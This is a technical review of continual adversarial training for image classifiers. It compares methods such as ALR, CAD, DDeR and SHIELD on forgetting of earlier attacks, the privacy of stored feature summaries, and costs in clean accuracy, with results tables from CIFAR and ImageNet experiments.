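Here h gives the logits, x_i is one of m clean training images, and C(x_i) contains the altered versions that the attack allows. The ℓ2 in the name refers to the distance between logits, so the method works with any attack. To save time, the method searches for the worst x′ in a single step. The penalty resembles the one in TRADES, which compares probabilities instead of logits.

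When an update uses only the newest attack, the penalty covers only that attack. It keeps d₂ small but does not directly limit d₁, the distance for an old attack, so the model can become sensitive to the old attack again.

### Regularisation with and without replay

ALR greatly reduced forgetting in the first update on CIFAR-10. When a model trained on ℓ2 attacks learned StAdv, the warping attack, its ℓ2 accuracy fell by 7.62 points with ALR (from 69.84% to 62.22%) and by 24.25 points without it. The table shows union accuracy over the attacks known so far. FT Croce is the form of replay that reruns one known attack per batch.

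| Newest attack | Newest attack only | Newest attack only, with ALR | FT Croce | FT Croce with ALR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StAdv | 41.05% | 55.04% | 48.13% | 55.83% |
| ℓ∞ | 7.95% | 36.66% | 28.96% | 35.68% |
| Recolor | 2.49% | 19.20% | 29.44% | 34.92% |

For two updates, ALR was a very good substitute for replay. It beat FT Croce alone by about seven points each time, and adding replay to ALR made little difference. Then, without replay, the Recolor update lowered accuracy under StAdv from 47.33% to 25.77% and under ℓ∞ from 42.08% to 27.43%. Union accuracy ended at 19.2% without replay and 34.92% with it. Training for 25 epochs per update instead of ten lowered union accuracy to 17.21% without replay and raised it to 36.83% with it.

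Much of ALR's benefit comes from the initial training, before any update. At that stage, the regularised ℓ2 model scored 48.23% under StAdv, which was not used in its training, while the ordinary ℓ2 model scored 2.08%. The regularised model's union accuracy over all four attacks was 31.27%, higher than after the three updates without replay.

Dai and colleagues' appendix shows the same pattern in most of their other sequences. This table gives union accuracy over all four attacks for a model trained only on the first attack ("no updates") and for models after three updates (the other columns).

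| Dataset and first attack | ALR, no updates | Newest attack only | Newest attack only, with ALR | FT Croce | FT Croce with ALR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 31.27% | 2.49% | 19.20% | 29.44% | 34.92% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 29.87% | 15.78% | 24.19% | 37.23% | 38.24% |
| ImageNette, ℓ2 | 18.01% | 22.55% | 35.62% | 36.31% | 42.62% |
| ImageNette, ℓ∞ | 52.92% | 50.29% | 42.96% | 50.55% | 51.95% |
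| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 4.37% | 1.42% | 3.83% | 10.57% | 8.11% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 8.62% | 9.92% | 7.99% | 15.83% | 15.96% |

In five of the six sequences, the regularised model did better with no updates than after three updates without replay. FT Croce alone beat ALR without replay in all six, though by less than a point in one. Adding ALR to FT Croce helped in five sequences, by 0.1 to 6.3 points, and hurt in one. Dai and colleagues say that ALR generally brings no improvement on CIFAR-100, where robustness to several attacks is hard to achieve.

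These comparisons are somewhat harsh on ALR, because Dai and colleagues designed it to complement replay, which is always available in their setting. ALR doesn't make replay much slower. On CIFAR-10, it lengthened the three FT Croce updates from 7.0 to 9.7 hours in total. It added more time to the initial training, which took 17.2 hours instead of 8.7.

ALR's reported accuracy under StAdv and Recolor may be somewhat too high. Dai and colleagues tested these attacks with 20 gradient-based steps, whereas their ℓ2 and ℓ∞ tests used the full AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free search. A penalty that limits changes in the logits could make gradients less useful to an attacker. Testing with a gradient-free warping attack would show whether this affected the results.

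### Random noise hurts during updates

Dai and colleagues also tried replacing the search for the worst x′ with random noise, which takes less computation. This worked well in initial training. With uniform noise, an ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 model's union accuracy over 12 kinds of attack rose from 0.10% to 6.23%, slightly more than with ALR, but its accuracy under the ℓ2 attack fell from 70.02% to 66.66%.

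During fine-tuning, however, uniform noise lowered union accuracy for many of the 144 pairs of initial and new attacks that Dai and colleagues tested on ImageNette. Gaussian noise also hurt, while ALR generally raised union accuracy, by as much as 8.66 points. Dai and colleagues suggest that noise regularisation reduces performance on the attacks used in training, which matters more during an update, when the model must learn a specific new attack.

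Part of the problem may be the strength of the noise, which ranged uniformly from −2 to 2 for each colour value. If those values ran from 0 to 1, as is usual, the noise would hide most of the picture. The penalty would then push the model to give similar logits to a photograph and to something close to static, which works against classifying the photograph correctly.

This result doesn't rule out every use of noise. AIR's regulariser also makes the model give similar outputs for an attacked image and a noisy copy, and Zhou and Hua found that it helped against both old and new attacks. Unlike Dai and colleagues' penalty, AIR also uses the old model's outputs to guide the new model on the noisy copies.

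### Both methods still need images

ALR doesn't need old attacks, but it still needs training images. Its penalty compares each altered image with the clean original, and the adversarial training loss needs the image's correct label. ALR would help a company that had lost the code for an old attack, but not a hospital that had to delete its patients' scans.

AIR needs less, because it uses only the current attack images, their labels and the previous model. In principle, the hospital could delete each stage's scans before the next stage began. But the published experiments use the same photographs at every stage, so the model keeps training on the same underlying pictures even after the old alterations are gone. This probably makes forgetting easier to prevent. A fairer test would divide CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs among the stages, so that each new attack came with new photographs.

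## Do feature summaries and attack-specific parameters avoid storing images?

Both CAD and DDeR let a defender delete the attacked images after each stage, but the defender has to keep statistics computed from them. CAD keeps one average feature vector per class and attack. DDeR keeps a mean and a covariance per attack, plus a few parameters specific to that attack. Each of CAD's averages may cover only ten images, so it could still reveal a good deal about the people in those images.

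### How CAD learns an attack from ten examples per class

CAD's feature extractor turns each image into a list of numbers, and its output layer turns that list into class scores. CAD first trains both on PGD images. For each later attack, it freezes the extractor and trains only the N new outputs for four epochs on the ten captured images per class.

Freezing the extractor doesn't prevent all forgetting, because a new output can score higher than the correct old one. Suppose "cat under PGD" used to get the highest score for a PGD image of a cat. If a new output for "dog under attack 5" scores higher, the model misclassifies the image, even though the old parameters haven't changed.

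CAD uses prototypes to prevent this. After each stage it computes

$$p_{c,i}=\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\varphi(x_j)$$

where φ is the extractor and x₁ to x_K are the K images of class c altered by attack i. It then deletes the images. At later stages, the output layer also trains on points generated from the stored prototypes, with their original labels, so the new outputs learn not to claim them. The prototypes stay valid because the extractor never changes.

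The other problem is overfitting, since ten images per class are very few. CAD prepares for this during its initial training by adding one placeholder class per real class for each attack still to come, which makes 80 for CIFAR-10's ten classes and eight later attacks. It blends the internal features of two attacked images from different classes and trains the network to assign the blend to a placeholder. This confines the real classes to tighter regions and leaves room for later attacks. A company would have to guess the number of later attacks, which Wang and colleagues knew in advance.

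### How much protection the averages preserve

Each row of the table shows CAD's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 over that row's attack and all earlier ones. The unlimited version of CAD has no restriction on memory or examples. CAD takes the idea of reserving space from FACT, a class-incremental method.

| Newest attack | CAD | Unlimited version | FACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 94.5% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
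| SNIM | 89.1% | 95.5% | 87.2% |
| VNIM | 90.5% | 95.1% | 86.4% |
| CW | 84.1% | 95.2% | 81.5% |
| DeepFool | 84.8% | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| EAD | 81.1% | 95.3% | 78.6% |
| EADEN | 82.1% | 94.6% | 78.4% |
| OnePixel | 82.8% | 96.0% | 78.2% |
| SparseFool | 78.2% | 95.2% | 74.6% |

CAD ends 17 points below the unlimited version. Elastic weight consolidation, which had the same ten examples per class, ended at only 22.2%.

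Replacing images with averages accounts for only part of the 17-point gap, because the unlimited version also gets 1,000 examples per class instead of ten and trains a separate network for every attack. A smaller experiment with four attacks (PGD, CW, EAD and OnePixel) tests the prototypes directly. Final average accuracy was 85.3% with the full method, 78.5% without prototypes and 71.8% without the reserved space. Removing the reserved space, which prepares the extractor for later attacks, therefore lowered accuracy about twice as much as removing the prototypes, which retain information about earlier attacks.

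The number of examples had little effect. With one example per class instead of ten, the average fell only to 83.4%, and with 15 it rose to 85.5%. The frozen extractor is a more likely limit on accuracy. If the features it learned from PGD images don't separate cats from dogs under a very different attack, a new output layer can't do much to separate them. When Wang and colleagues plotted the features of attacked test images, the classes were harder to tell apart under OnePixel than under PGD.

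CAD's results on ImageNet-100 also point to the extractor. All nine attacks there were related to PGD and had the same kind of budget, and CAD averaged 82.6% against 83.3% for the unlimited version. The gap was 17 points on CIFAR-10, where some attacks changed a few pixels by a large amount. The datasets also differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but AIR likewise did well on similar attacks and poorly when a patch attack came before FGSM.

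An average over attacks also can't show how much of the decline is forgetting. CAD averaged 82.8% over eight attacks and 78.2% over nine, so the sum of its separate accuracies rose by 41.4 points when SparseFool was added. CAD may have scored 41.4% under SparseFool and forgotten nothing, or it may have scored 90% and lost about six points under each of the other eight attacks.

The experiments probably make CAD's task easier than it would be in practice. The ten examples per class are altered versions of training images, and the extractor has already trained on PGD versions of the same images. In practice, the captured images would be new to the extractor.

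### DDeR's experts and routers

DDeR starts from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, and keeps CLIP's parameters frozen. Each of its shared experts is a low-rank adapter, which changes a large weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices. Changing every entry in a 768-by-768 matrix directly would take 589,824 trainable numbers, while a rank-4 adapter needs 6,144.

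The router for an attack weights the experts' outputs for each image:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}W_i\,M_i(x),\qquad W=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{top}_k(R^{t}(\mathbf f))\big)$$

M_i is an expert, R^t is the router for attack t, and **f** contains the image's features. The router gives every expert a score, keeps the k highest scores and converts them into weights that add up to 1. With k = 2 and top scores of 2 and 1, the weights are 73% and 27%.

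DDeR keeps its old routers fixed, but training on each new attack changes the experts they use. To limit the damage, DDeR saves the most active experts before each update and afterwards averages the old and new versions equally. If training starts from the saved version, averaging undoes half of the change. The old routers never trained with the resulting experts, so DDeR may still forget earlier attacks despite its attack-specific parameters.

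The Adversarial Sentinel Network learns an artificial caption for each attack, made of 16 vectors of 512 numbers each plus a word for the attack type. CLIP's text encoder turns the caption into a feature vector, and the network sends each image to the router whose caption matches it best.

The sentinel has to learn to tell attacks apart, but at each stage it has images of only one. DDeR therefore stores the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features for every past attack and draws artificial features from them:

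$$f=\mu+Lz,\qquad \Sigma=LL^{\top}$$

Here z is a list of random numbers from the standard normal distribution. Suppose two unrelated features have means of 2 and 5 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. If z is (1, −2), the artificial example is (3, 4).

These artificial features have no class labels, because DDeR keeps one mean for each attack, covering images of every class. They can help the sentinel keep recognizing PGD images in general but, unlike CAD's prototypes, can't help the classifier keep recognizing a cat in an image altered by PGD.

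### Does the gain come from routing or resampling?

Wang and colleagues added DDeR's components one at a time on ImageNet-1K, after training on FGSM, PGD, CW, AutoAttack and DeepFool. The table averages the results over the five attacks.

| Version | Average under attack | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Without DDeR's components | 50.58% | 49.33% |
| Shared experts and routers | 56.81% | 54.46% |
| The same, with resampled features | 58.29% | 56.17% |
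| The same, with the sentinel | 65.48% | 66.46% |
| With both | 68.55% | 70.34% |

The sentinel alone added 8.7 points, and resampling alone added 1.5. Adding resampling to the sentinel gave another 3.1 points. Most of the gain therefore comes from the sentinel's routing, and a defender who stored no statistics would apparently keep most of it. The absolute scores are doubtful measures of robustness, because the attacked images were probably not all computed against the model under test.

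In the second-last row, the sentinel raised accuracy by 8.7 points and clean accuracy by 12 without resampling. This is puzzling because Wang and colleagues explain that the sentinel fails without resampling, since each stage trains it on one attack in isolation. Either it chooses routers better than they expected, or it helps in a way that has little to do with choosing the right one. They could have settled this by reporting how often the sentinel picks the matching router, or by testing DDeR with the correct router supplied and with a random one, but the main paper does neither.

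DDeR averaged 62.3% accuracy over a longer sequence of seven attacks, compared with 56.1% for SSEAT, which uses a replay buffer. DDeR's accuracies under the different attacks were within four points of each other, so it showed no clear sign of forgetting the early ones.

In *Robustness Under Data Scarcity*, the follow-up to DDeR for defenders with few examples, Wang and colleagues replace the single bell curve, or Gaussian, with a mixture of several overlapping Gaussians. According to the paper's supplementary materials, features drawn from the mixture match real adversarial features better than features drawn from a single Gaussian.

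### A network that generates other networks

*SHIELD* (Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea of task-specific parameters further. It trains a hypernetwork, a network that outputs all the weights of another network. Each task has a short list of numbers, called an embedding, which the hypernetwork turns into a classifier for that task. To prevent forgetting, training penalises any change in the classifiers that the hypernetwork generates from old embeddings. SHIELD also trains on ranges instead of single pixel values, which doesn't require attacked images. It computes how far each class score could move if every pixel varied within the budget, and penalises the worst case.

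In SHIELD's main tests, successive tasks bring new classes or altered digits, but the attack stays the same. On Split CIFAR-100, its average accuracy under AutoAttack was 63.08% when the test specified which of the ten tasks each image came from. Without this information, SHIELD generated all ten classifiers and used the most confident one. Its accuracy then fell to 15.17% under AutoAttack, and from 67.45% to 23.11% on clean images. If we assume that identifying the task and the class are independent, SHIELD picked the right task for about a third of clean images and a quarter of attacked ones.

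Krukowski and colleagues also tested SHIELD on CIFAR-100 with AIR's sequence of clean images, FGSM and PGD. SHIELD scored 27.82% under PGD and AIR 23.04%. However, the two methods used different networks. It is also unclear from the description whether SHIELD knew which stage each test image belonged to, and this matters a great deal given the results above.

### What happens when the wrong router gets an image?

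A mistake costs DDeR less than it costs SHIELD. In Split CIFAR-100, the wrong classifier doesn't even have the right class among its answers. DDeR's routers all lead to the same classes, so an image can go to the wrong one and still come out as "cat". If the sentinel picks the matching router for a share q of images, accuracy is

$$A=q\,a_{\text{match}}+(1-q)\,a_{\text{other}}$$

where a_match and a_other are the accuracies with a matching and a non-matching router. With made-up values of 70% and 40%, and q at 90%, accuracy is 67%. The defender would hardly notice the sentinel's errors.

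An adaptive attacker, however, can raise the sentinel's error rate. In the example, if every image went to a non-matching router, accuracy would be at most 40%, and probably lower because the attacker can choose the weakest router. Every new attack the defender learns gives the attacker another router to choose from.

The attacker also has to mislead both the sentinel and the classifier with one small perturbation. A perturbation that the sentinel classifies as FGSM may be poor at fooling the classifier. How much this helps the defense depends on the networks, and measuring it would require a white-box attack on the whole system.

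Some evidence suggests that mismatched routers can still be useful. Wang and colleagues tested DDeR on five alterations, including artificial fog and snow, that it had not trained on and had no matching router for. It scored between 47.49% and 60.45%, beating all six competing methods each time, by 0.6 to 9.1 points. However, the test did not include any attempt to mislead the sentinel.

CAD has no routers, but it has a similar weak point in the small network that sets how much weight to give its defence model and the original classifier. On ImageNet-100, the original classifier scored at most 0.2% under each of the nine attacks, so most of the protection is lost if the small network classifies an attacked image as clean. This network learned to recognise tampering from images with added random noise. Its training included no attacks aimed at itself, so an attacker who knew about it would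 have good reason to target it first.

### How much space the summaries save

Suppose a defender has 100 classes and nine attacks, and the extractor produces 2,048 features, each stored in four bytes. CAD's prototypes then take up

$$100\times 9\times 2{,}048\times 4 \approx 7.4\ \text{million bytes}$$

Ten images of 224 by 224 pixels for each class and attack, at one byte per colour value, would take up

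$$100\times 9\times 10\times 224\times 224\times 3 \approx 1.35\ \text{billion bytes}$$

The images take up about 184 times as much space. The size of DDeR's statistics doesn't depend on the number of classes. The paper's formulas could mean that DDeR stores either the full covariance of the features or only the variance of each one. With 512 features, a mean and a full covariance take up about 0.53 megabytes per attack, or 4.7 megabytes for nine attacks. Storing only the variances instead of the full covariance would reduce the total for nine attacks to 37 kilobytes.

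Even the cheapest memory card holds 1.35 gigabytes, so storage alone would be a weak reason for most defenders to give up the images.

Wang and colleagues report a much larger saving for CAD. On CIFAR-10, its stored data took up 100.4 kilobytes after the third new attack, while the unlimited version's took up 504 megabytes, about 5,000 times as much. But the unlimited version stores 1,000 images per class for each attack, while CAD receives only ten per class. Storing those ten per class would take about 307 kilobytes per attack at one byte per value, roughly 12 times as much as the prototypes.

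Much of DDeR's reported memory saving probably comes from training only 58,000 parameters, while the methods it was compared with train at least 82 million. DDeR's peak memory use in training was 19.4 gigabytes, compared with 32.5 for SSEAT. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to SSEAT's stored samples, but the five other methods without SSEAT's buffer also used more memory than DDeR, between 22.5 and 28.4 gigabytes.

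Deleting the images has practical drawbacks that none of these figures include. Stored features work only with the extractor that produced them, so if the company moves to a better extractor, it has to discard its old prototypes. If it had kept the images, it could run them through the new extractor. Labelling mistakes are also harder to correct. One mislabelled image among ten shifts a prototype by a tenth of the distance between that image's features and the average of the others, and once the images are deleted, nobody can find out which one was mislabelled.

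### What can someone learn from an average of ten images?

The DDeR paper states that storing statistics removes the need to keep historical training data, "thereby avoiding privacy issues". Krukowski and colleagues similarly describe SHIELD as ensuring privacy because it needs no replay buffer. Both claims rest on the absence of stored images. The main texts of the CAD and DDeR papers report neither a privacy attack nor a formal privacy guarantee, and SHIELD's experiments don't include a privacy attack either.

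A feature vector may contain enough information to rebuild the image it came from. An attacker who has the extractor can run public photographs through it and train a second network to turn the features back into images. CAD trains its extractor on PGD images, which might make this easier if Torp and colleagues are right that robustness helps an attacker reconstruct faces.

Averaging feature vectors gives some protection, but how much depends on the classes. An image reconstructed from the average of ten different cats would probably show a generic cat. In face recognition, each class is one person, whose photographs share a face but differ in lighting, pose and background, so averaging blurs the background and keeps the face. Many face recognition systems deliberately store a similar vector to recognise people. A company could hardly call such a vector anonymous, and the GDPR's strict rule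 for biometric data could well apply to it.

The protection disappears when a class has only one example, because the prototype is then that image's feature vector. CAD loses little accuracy with one example per class, so this setting is attractive to a defender who has few captured images, but it is the worst one for privacy. Even with ten images, someone who has nine of them can subtract their features from ten times the average and recover the tenth image's features exactly.

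Membership inference doesn't require any reconstruction. Suppose an attacker has an attacked photograph x and wants to know whether it contributed to a prototype p. If the attacker can estimate m, the typical features of that class under that attack, a simple test is

$$s=(\varphi(x)-m)\cdot(p-m)$$

Each image used to compute the prototype pulls it slightly toward that image's own features, which raises s. In the ideal case for the attacker, where d features vary independently and by the same amount, the mean s is √(d/K) standard deviations higher for images in the prototype than for other images. With 2,048 features and ten images, that is about 14 standard deviations, so the attacker would almost never be wrong. Real features are highly correlated. If they were equivalent to only 50 independent features, the gap would shrink to 2.2 standard deviations, and the attacker would still do much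 better than guessing.

The same calculation gives a much smaller gap for DDeR, because its means cover every image altered by an attack. The ImageNet-1K training set has about 1.28 million images, so with 512 features the gap is 0.02 standard deviations, and the mean reveals practically nothing about any one photograph. The covariance contains many more numbers and could reveal somewhat more. The mean would also reveal more about each image if a company had captured only a few hundred, and a Gaussian mixture could do the same if one of its components covered just a handful.

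The defender could add random noise to the summaries to get a differential privacy guarantee. If every feature vector has length 1, replacing one of ten images can move the average by at most 0.2. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the standard method requires noise with a standard deviation of about 0.97 in every feature. Over 2,048 features, the noise would be about 44 times as long as the prototype and would obscure it completely. For a mean over 1.28 million images, the same guarantee needs noise of only about 0.02% of the length of a feature vector. DDeR could therefore protect its means with very little noise, but CAD would have to average over far more images to protect its prototypes this way.

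A privacy guarantee for the feature summaries would not cover the trained model. CAD trains its new outputs directly on the ten captured images per class, and DDeR trains its experts and routers on the attacked images at each stage. Deleting those images and adding noise to the summaries therefore does not protect the model itself against membership inference.

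## What does each approach cost in accuracy?

Most of a robust classifier's loss in clean accuracy comes from adversarial training itself. Preserving protection against earlier attacks through later updates lowers clean accuracy by only a few more points, and in some experiments replay recovered clean accuracy that plain sequential training had lost.

### Three different trade-offs

In the DDeR paper, Wang and colleagues complain that AIR-style methods lead to performance trade-offs, but they don't say which performance they mean. A model can become more robust and less accurate on clean images. It can learn a new attack and lose protection against an old one. Or it can spread its protection over many attacks and end up weaker against each of them than a specialist would be. All of these losses appear in Dai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results:

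| Training | Clean | ℓ2 | StAdv | Union of four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 only | 91.17% | 69.70% | 2.08% | 1.24% |
| ℓ2, then StAdv without replay | 80.89% | 45.45% | 54.50% | 5.87% |
| From scratch, worst of four attacks per image | 84.30% | 57.62% | 52.30% | 37.44% |

An ordinary network of the same design scores 96.0% on clean CIFAR-10 images, according to Bunzel, so training on ℓ2 attacks lowered clean accuracy by about five points. The StAdv update then added protection against StAdv attacks but lowered ℓ2 accuracy by 24 points. The model in the last row is 12 points less accurate under ℓ2 attacks than the ℓ2 specialist, but its union accuracy is 30 times as high. A company that expected only ℓ2 attacks would be better off with the specialist.

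### What adversarial training costs by itself

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy but not the accuracy the same network would have reached with ordinary training. VanillaBench (Bunzel, July 2026) adds this comparison for the 186 models on the RobustBench leaderboard. The table gives averages, with the gaps in percentage points.

| Dataset and attack budget | Clean accuracy of robust models | Gap to a matched ordinary model | Gap, exact matches only | Gap to the best ordinary model |
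|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 91.79% | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 87.49% | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 73.12% | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66.61% | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |

Comparing robust models with the best ordinary model exaggerates how much accuracy they lose, because the best ordinary classifiers often use newer and stronger designs. Bunzel therefore looked up, for each robust model, the published clean accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture. Bunzel found an exact match for only 90 models, used a related architecture with a known score for another 94, and found neither for two.

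Some of the proxies are poor. Many of the robust models use WideResNet-70-16, a very large network with no published ordinary score, so Bunzel substitutes the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, which scores 95.34% on CIFAR-10. WideResNet-28-10, which is also much smaller than WideResNet-70-16, scores higher, at 96.0%, so the CIFAR-10 gaps are probably a little too small.

On CIFAR-100 the error seems to go in the opposite direction. Bunzel reports that the most robust CIFAR-100 model has 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its proxy. That implies the proxy scored 95.34%, which is exactly its CIFAR-10 score, while an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. A CIFAR-10 figure seems to have ended up in the CIFAR-100 comparison by mistake, which would make the 17.5-point gap too large. The 14.0-point gap from exact matches is more reliable, although it comes from only ten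 models.

Comparing models with the same architecture doesn't control for differences in training. About a quarter of the robust models in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ group used extra training data, which probably raised their clean accuracy and made the accuracy loss from robust training look smaller than it is.

### Why robustness costs accuracy

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that the trade-off is inherent, because an attacker can easily reverse some of the patterns that help a classifier on clean images. For example, suppose there are two classes, labelled +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of 100 weak, independent features averages 0.3 times the label, with a standard deviation of 1.

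A classifier that adds up the weak features gets an average total of 30 on the correct side of zero, with a standard deviation of 10, so it is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.6 moves the total by 60, which puts the average just as far on the wrong side and cuts accuracy to 0.1%. The same shift can't change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature scores 95% with or without the attack. When there is no attack, this robust classifier is almost five percentage points less accurate than the first, and more training data wouldn't close the gap.

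Hongyang Zhang and colleagues, who introduced TRADES, divided the errors under attack into two parts:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{clean error}+\text{boundary error}$$

The boundary error is the share of images that the model classifies correctly until an attack pushes them across a class boundary. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in VanillaBench has a clean error of 6.4% and a boundary error of 18.3%, for a total error under attack of 24.7%. Training that moves the boundaries away from most images can put others on the wrong side, so a smaller boundary error may come with a larger clean error, but both errors can also fall together.

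Tianyu Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that part of the conflict between robustness and accuracy comes from how researchers define robustness. The usual definition requires a model to give the same answer for every perturbation within the budget, even where the correct class probabilities would change slightly. They proposed a definition under which the two are compatible.

The leaderboard suggests that the trade-off can shrink. The ten most robust models in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ group average 93.65% on clean images, six points above the average for the whole group, so better training has improved clean and robust accuracy together. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024. One ImageNet model beat its matched ordinary network by 0.39 points, though many of Bunzel's scores for ordinary ImageNet networks come from an older training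 recipe. The toy calculation proves that some data force a trade-off, but it doesn't prove that photographs do. People recognise a cat equally well before and after an attack of 8/255, so the photographs must contain enough information for a classifier to do the same.

Zhou and Hua suggest another cause, which is that the model forgets clean images in the same way as it forgets old attacks. They treat clean images as the first task in a sequence. On CIFAR-10, their results support this for FGSM but much less for PGD:

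| Sequence | Method | Clean | Under the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, then FGSM | No remedy | 70.60% | 49.30% |
| | AIR | 76.73% | 51.48% |
| | Joint training | 86.10% | 47.65% |
| Clean images, then PGD | No remedy | 71.09% | 45.52% |
| | AIR | 75.53% | 45.14% |
| | Joint training | 72.58% | 44.86% |

With FGSM, joint training on both kinds of image recovered 15.5 points of clean accuracy and lowered accuracy under attack by less than two points, so most of the sequential model's loss was avoidable. With PGD, joint training recovered only 1.5 points, which suggests a real conflict between clean accuracy and robustness. AIR still recovered 4.4 points while losing only 0.4 under PGD, so joint training had not recovered as much as possible.

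### Does replay lower clean accuracy?

In SSEAT's main experiment, replay raised clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model ended with 60.52% clean accuracy without any protection against forgetting, and 81.92% with the full method. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 47.25% and 63.37%.

The ablation, a separate run, separates replay from the consistency loss, which keeps the new model's outputs close to the old model's:

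| Version | Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Replay alone | 81.97% |
| Consistency loss alone | 80.22% |
| Both | 82.92% |

Replay alone recovers about 21 points of accuracy compared with the unprotected model in the main experiment. The consistency loss alone recovers almost 20 without storing any images. Either one is nearly enough by itself, so a defender who cared only about clean accuracy could do without the replay buffer.

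Replay probably helps clean accuracy here because SSEAT's buffer includes clean images. A buffer with only attacked images might help less. Even the full method's clean accuracy is 11 points below that of an ordinary ResNet-18, which scores 93.02% according to Bunzel, and about one point below the 83.01% that Wang and colleagues measured for ordinary PGD adversarial training. The one-point difference amounts to 11 test images, so it could easily be chance.

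More attack data did lower SSEAT's clean accuracy somewhat:

| Attacked images per stage | Clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81.50% | 75.35% |
| 500 | 79.65% | 88.04% |
| 1,000 | 78.80% | 92.13% |

Wang and colleagues see this as the usual trade-off between robustness and accuracy. The drop of 2.7 points is 27 images out of 1,000, so it is suggestive at best. Replay didn't cause it, because a larger set of new attack images gives clean images a smaller share of the training with or without a buffer. The gain under PGD is doubtful too, because the model seems to have learned to recognise the alterations.

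The DDeR paper compares SSEAT, which uses replay, with PGD adversarial training that uses distillation and no buffer, on four attack sequences with ImageNet-1K. SSEAT's clean accuracy was 0.9 points higher in one sequence and 0.2, 0.6 and 3.7 points lower in the others. If replay lowers clean accuracy, the effect is small and inconsistent. When Mahdi and colleagues replayed the previous epoch's attacked images during training on a single attack, clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose to 56.81%, and robustness also rose.

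### Clean accuracy bought by forgetting

Dai and colleagues' experiments are a better test because they replay only freshly computed attacked images. The table shows clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after each update. FT Croce replays one known attack per batch, FT MAX uses the worst known attack for each image, and ALR is the penalty on changes in the logits.

| Latest attack | Newest attack only | FT Croce | FT Croce with ALR | FT MAX |
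|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 (initial training) | 91.17% | 91.17% | 89.43% | 91.17% |
| StAdv | 80.89% | 84.70% | 86.03% | 83.73% |
| ℓ∞ | 87.99% | 85.05% | 86.57% | 83.16% |
| Recolor | 90.41% | 86.64% | 87.62% | 83.64% |

Replay raised clean accuracy by almost four points after the StAdv update but lowered it by almost four after the Recolor update. The likely reason is that robustness to StAdv reduces clean accuracy. The reduction is largest when a model trains only on StAdv, and mixing in ℓ2 images makes it smaller. Later, the model without replay recovers its clean accuracy by forgetting StAdv, while the models with replay stay robust to StAdv and their clean accuracy remains reduced.

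The unprotected model's accuracy is 90.41% on clean images but only 3.93% under StAdv, so its clean accuracy alone makes it look better than it is. Replay with ALR reaches 87.62% on clean images and 58.50% under StAdv. It loses 2.8 points of clean accuracy but gains almost 55 points under StAdv and 32 points of union accuracy, which is an excellent trade-off for a system that anyone might attack.

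Moving from FT Croce with ALR to FT MAX lowers clean accuracy by another four points and raises union accuracy by only 1.1 points. Training from scratch on the worst attack for each image gives 84.30% clean accuracy, slightly better than FT MAX.

ALR lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points in the initial training, although the regularised model had higher clean accuracy than the ordinary one by the end of the FT Croce sequence. In two-attack tests on ImageNette, adding ALR during fine-tuning generally lowered clean accuracy. A penalty based on random noise needs less computation than ALR but can lower clean accuracy much more. For a model trained on ℓ∞ attacks, clean accuracy fell from 85.53% to 78.04% with uniform noise and to 83.18% with ALR.

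### Giving up new protection to keep the old

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, measured how training on one attack changes robustness to others. They took a CIFAR-10 model that resisted ℓ∞ attacks, fine-tuned it on one attack after another for three epochs each, and recorded the change in accuracy under every attack. The changes across all pairs of training and test attacks added up to −35.5 percentage points, so the updates lowered accuracy more than they raised it.

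Training on ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks improved robustness to most "semantic" attacks, such as artificial fog, blur or snow, but training on most semantic attacks reduced robustness to ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. A defender who can choose the order might therefore lose less robustness by training on semantic attacks early in the sequence rather than late.

The paper also estimates how far an update can go before it does net harm. Suppose a model already resists one attack and is now learning another. Let R be its average loss under the two, g the length of R's gradient, d the distance that the parameters move, and λ the sharpest curvature of R. Let ψ be the angle between R's gradient and the gradient for the new attack alone. Then approximately

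$$\Delta R\;\le\;-\,g\,d\cos\psi+\tfrac12\lambda d^2$$

The average loss is sure to fall, within this approximation, if

$$d<\frac{2g\cos\psi}{\lambda}$$

With g = 1, λ = 10 and an angle of 60°, the safe distance is 0.1. At 84°, where the attacks conflict more, it shrinks to about 0.02. Wang and colleagues conclude that excessive parameter movement is the main cause of forgetting, but under the formula a wide angle or sharp curvature can contribute just as much. Their remedy, CAS, switches between attacks during training and favours those that also help against the others. Its loss also includes the clean images, to limit the damage to clean accuracy.

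AIR has only the newest attack's images to work with, and it sometimes pays for old protection with new. When a CIFAR-10 model learned PGD and then FGSM, AIR gained about 26 points under PGD and lost eight under FGSM. The exchange rate varies a great deal across Zhou and Hua's experiments. This table gives the change in percentage points compared with no remedy:

| Dataset and sequence | Old task | New task |
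|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD then FGSM | +93.7 | +1.0 |
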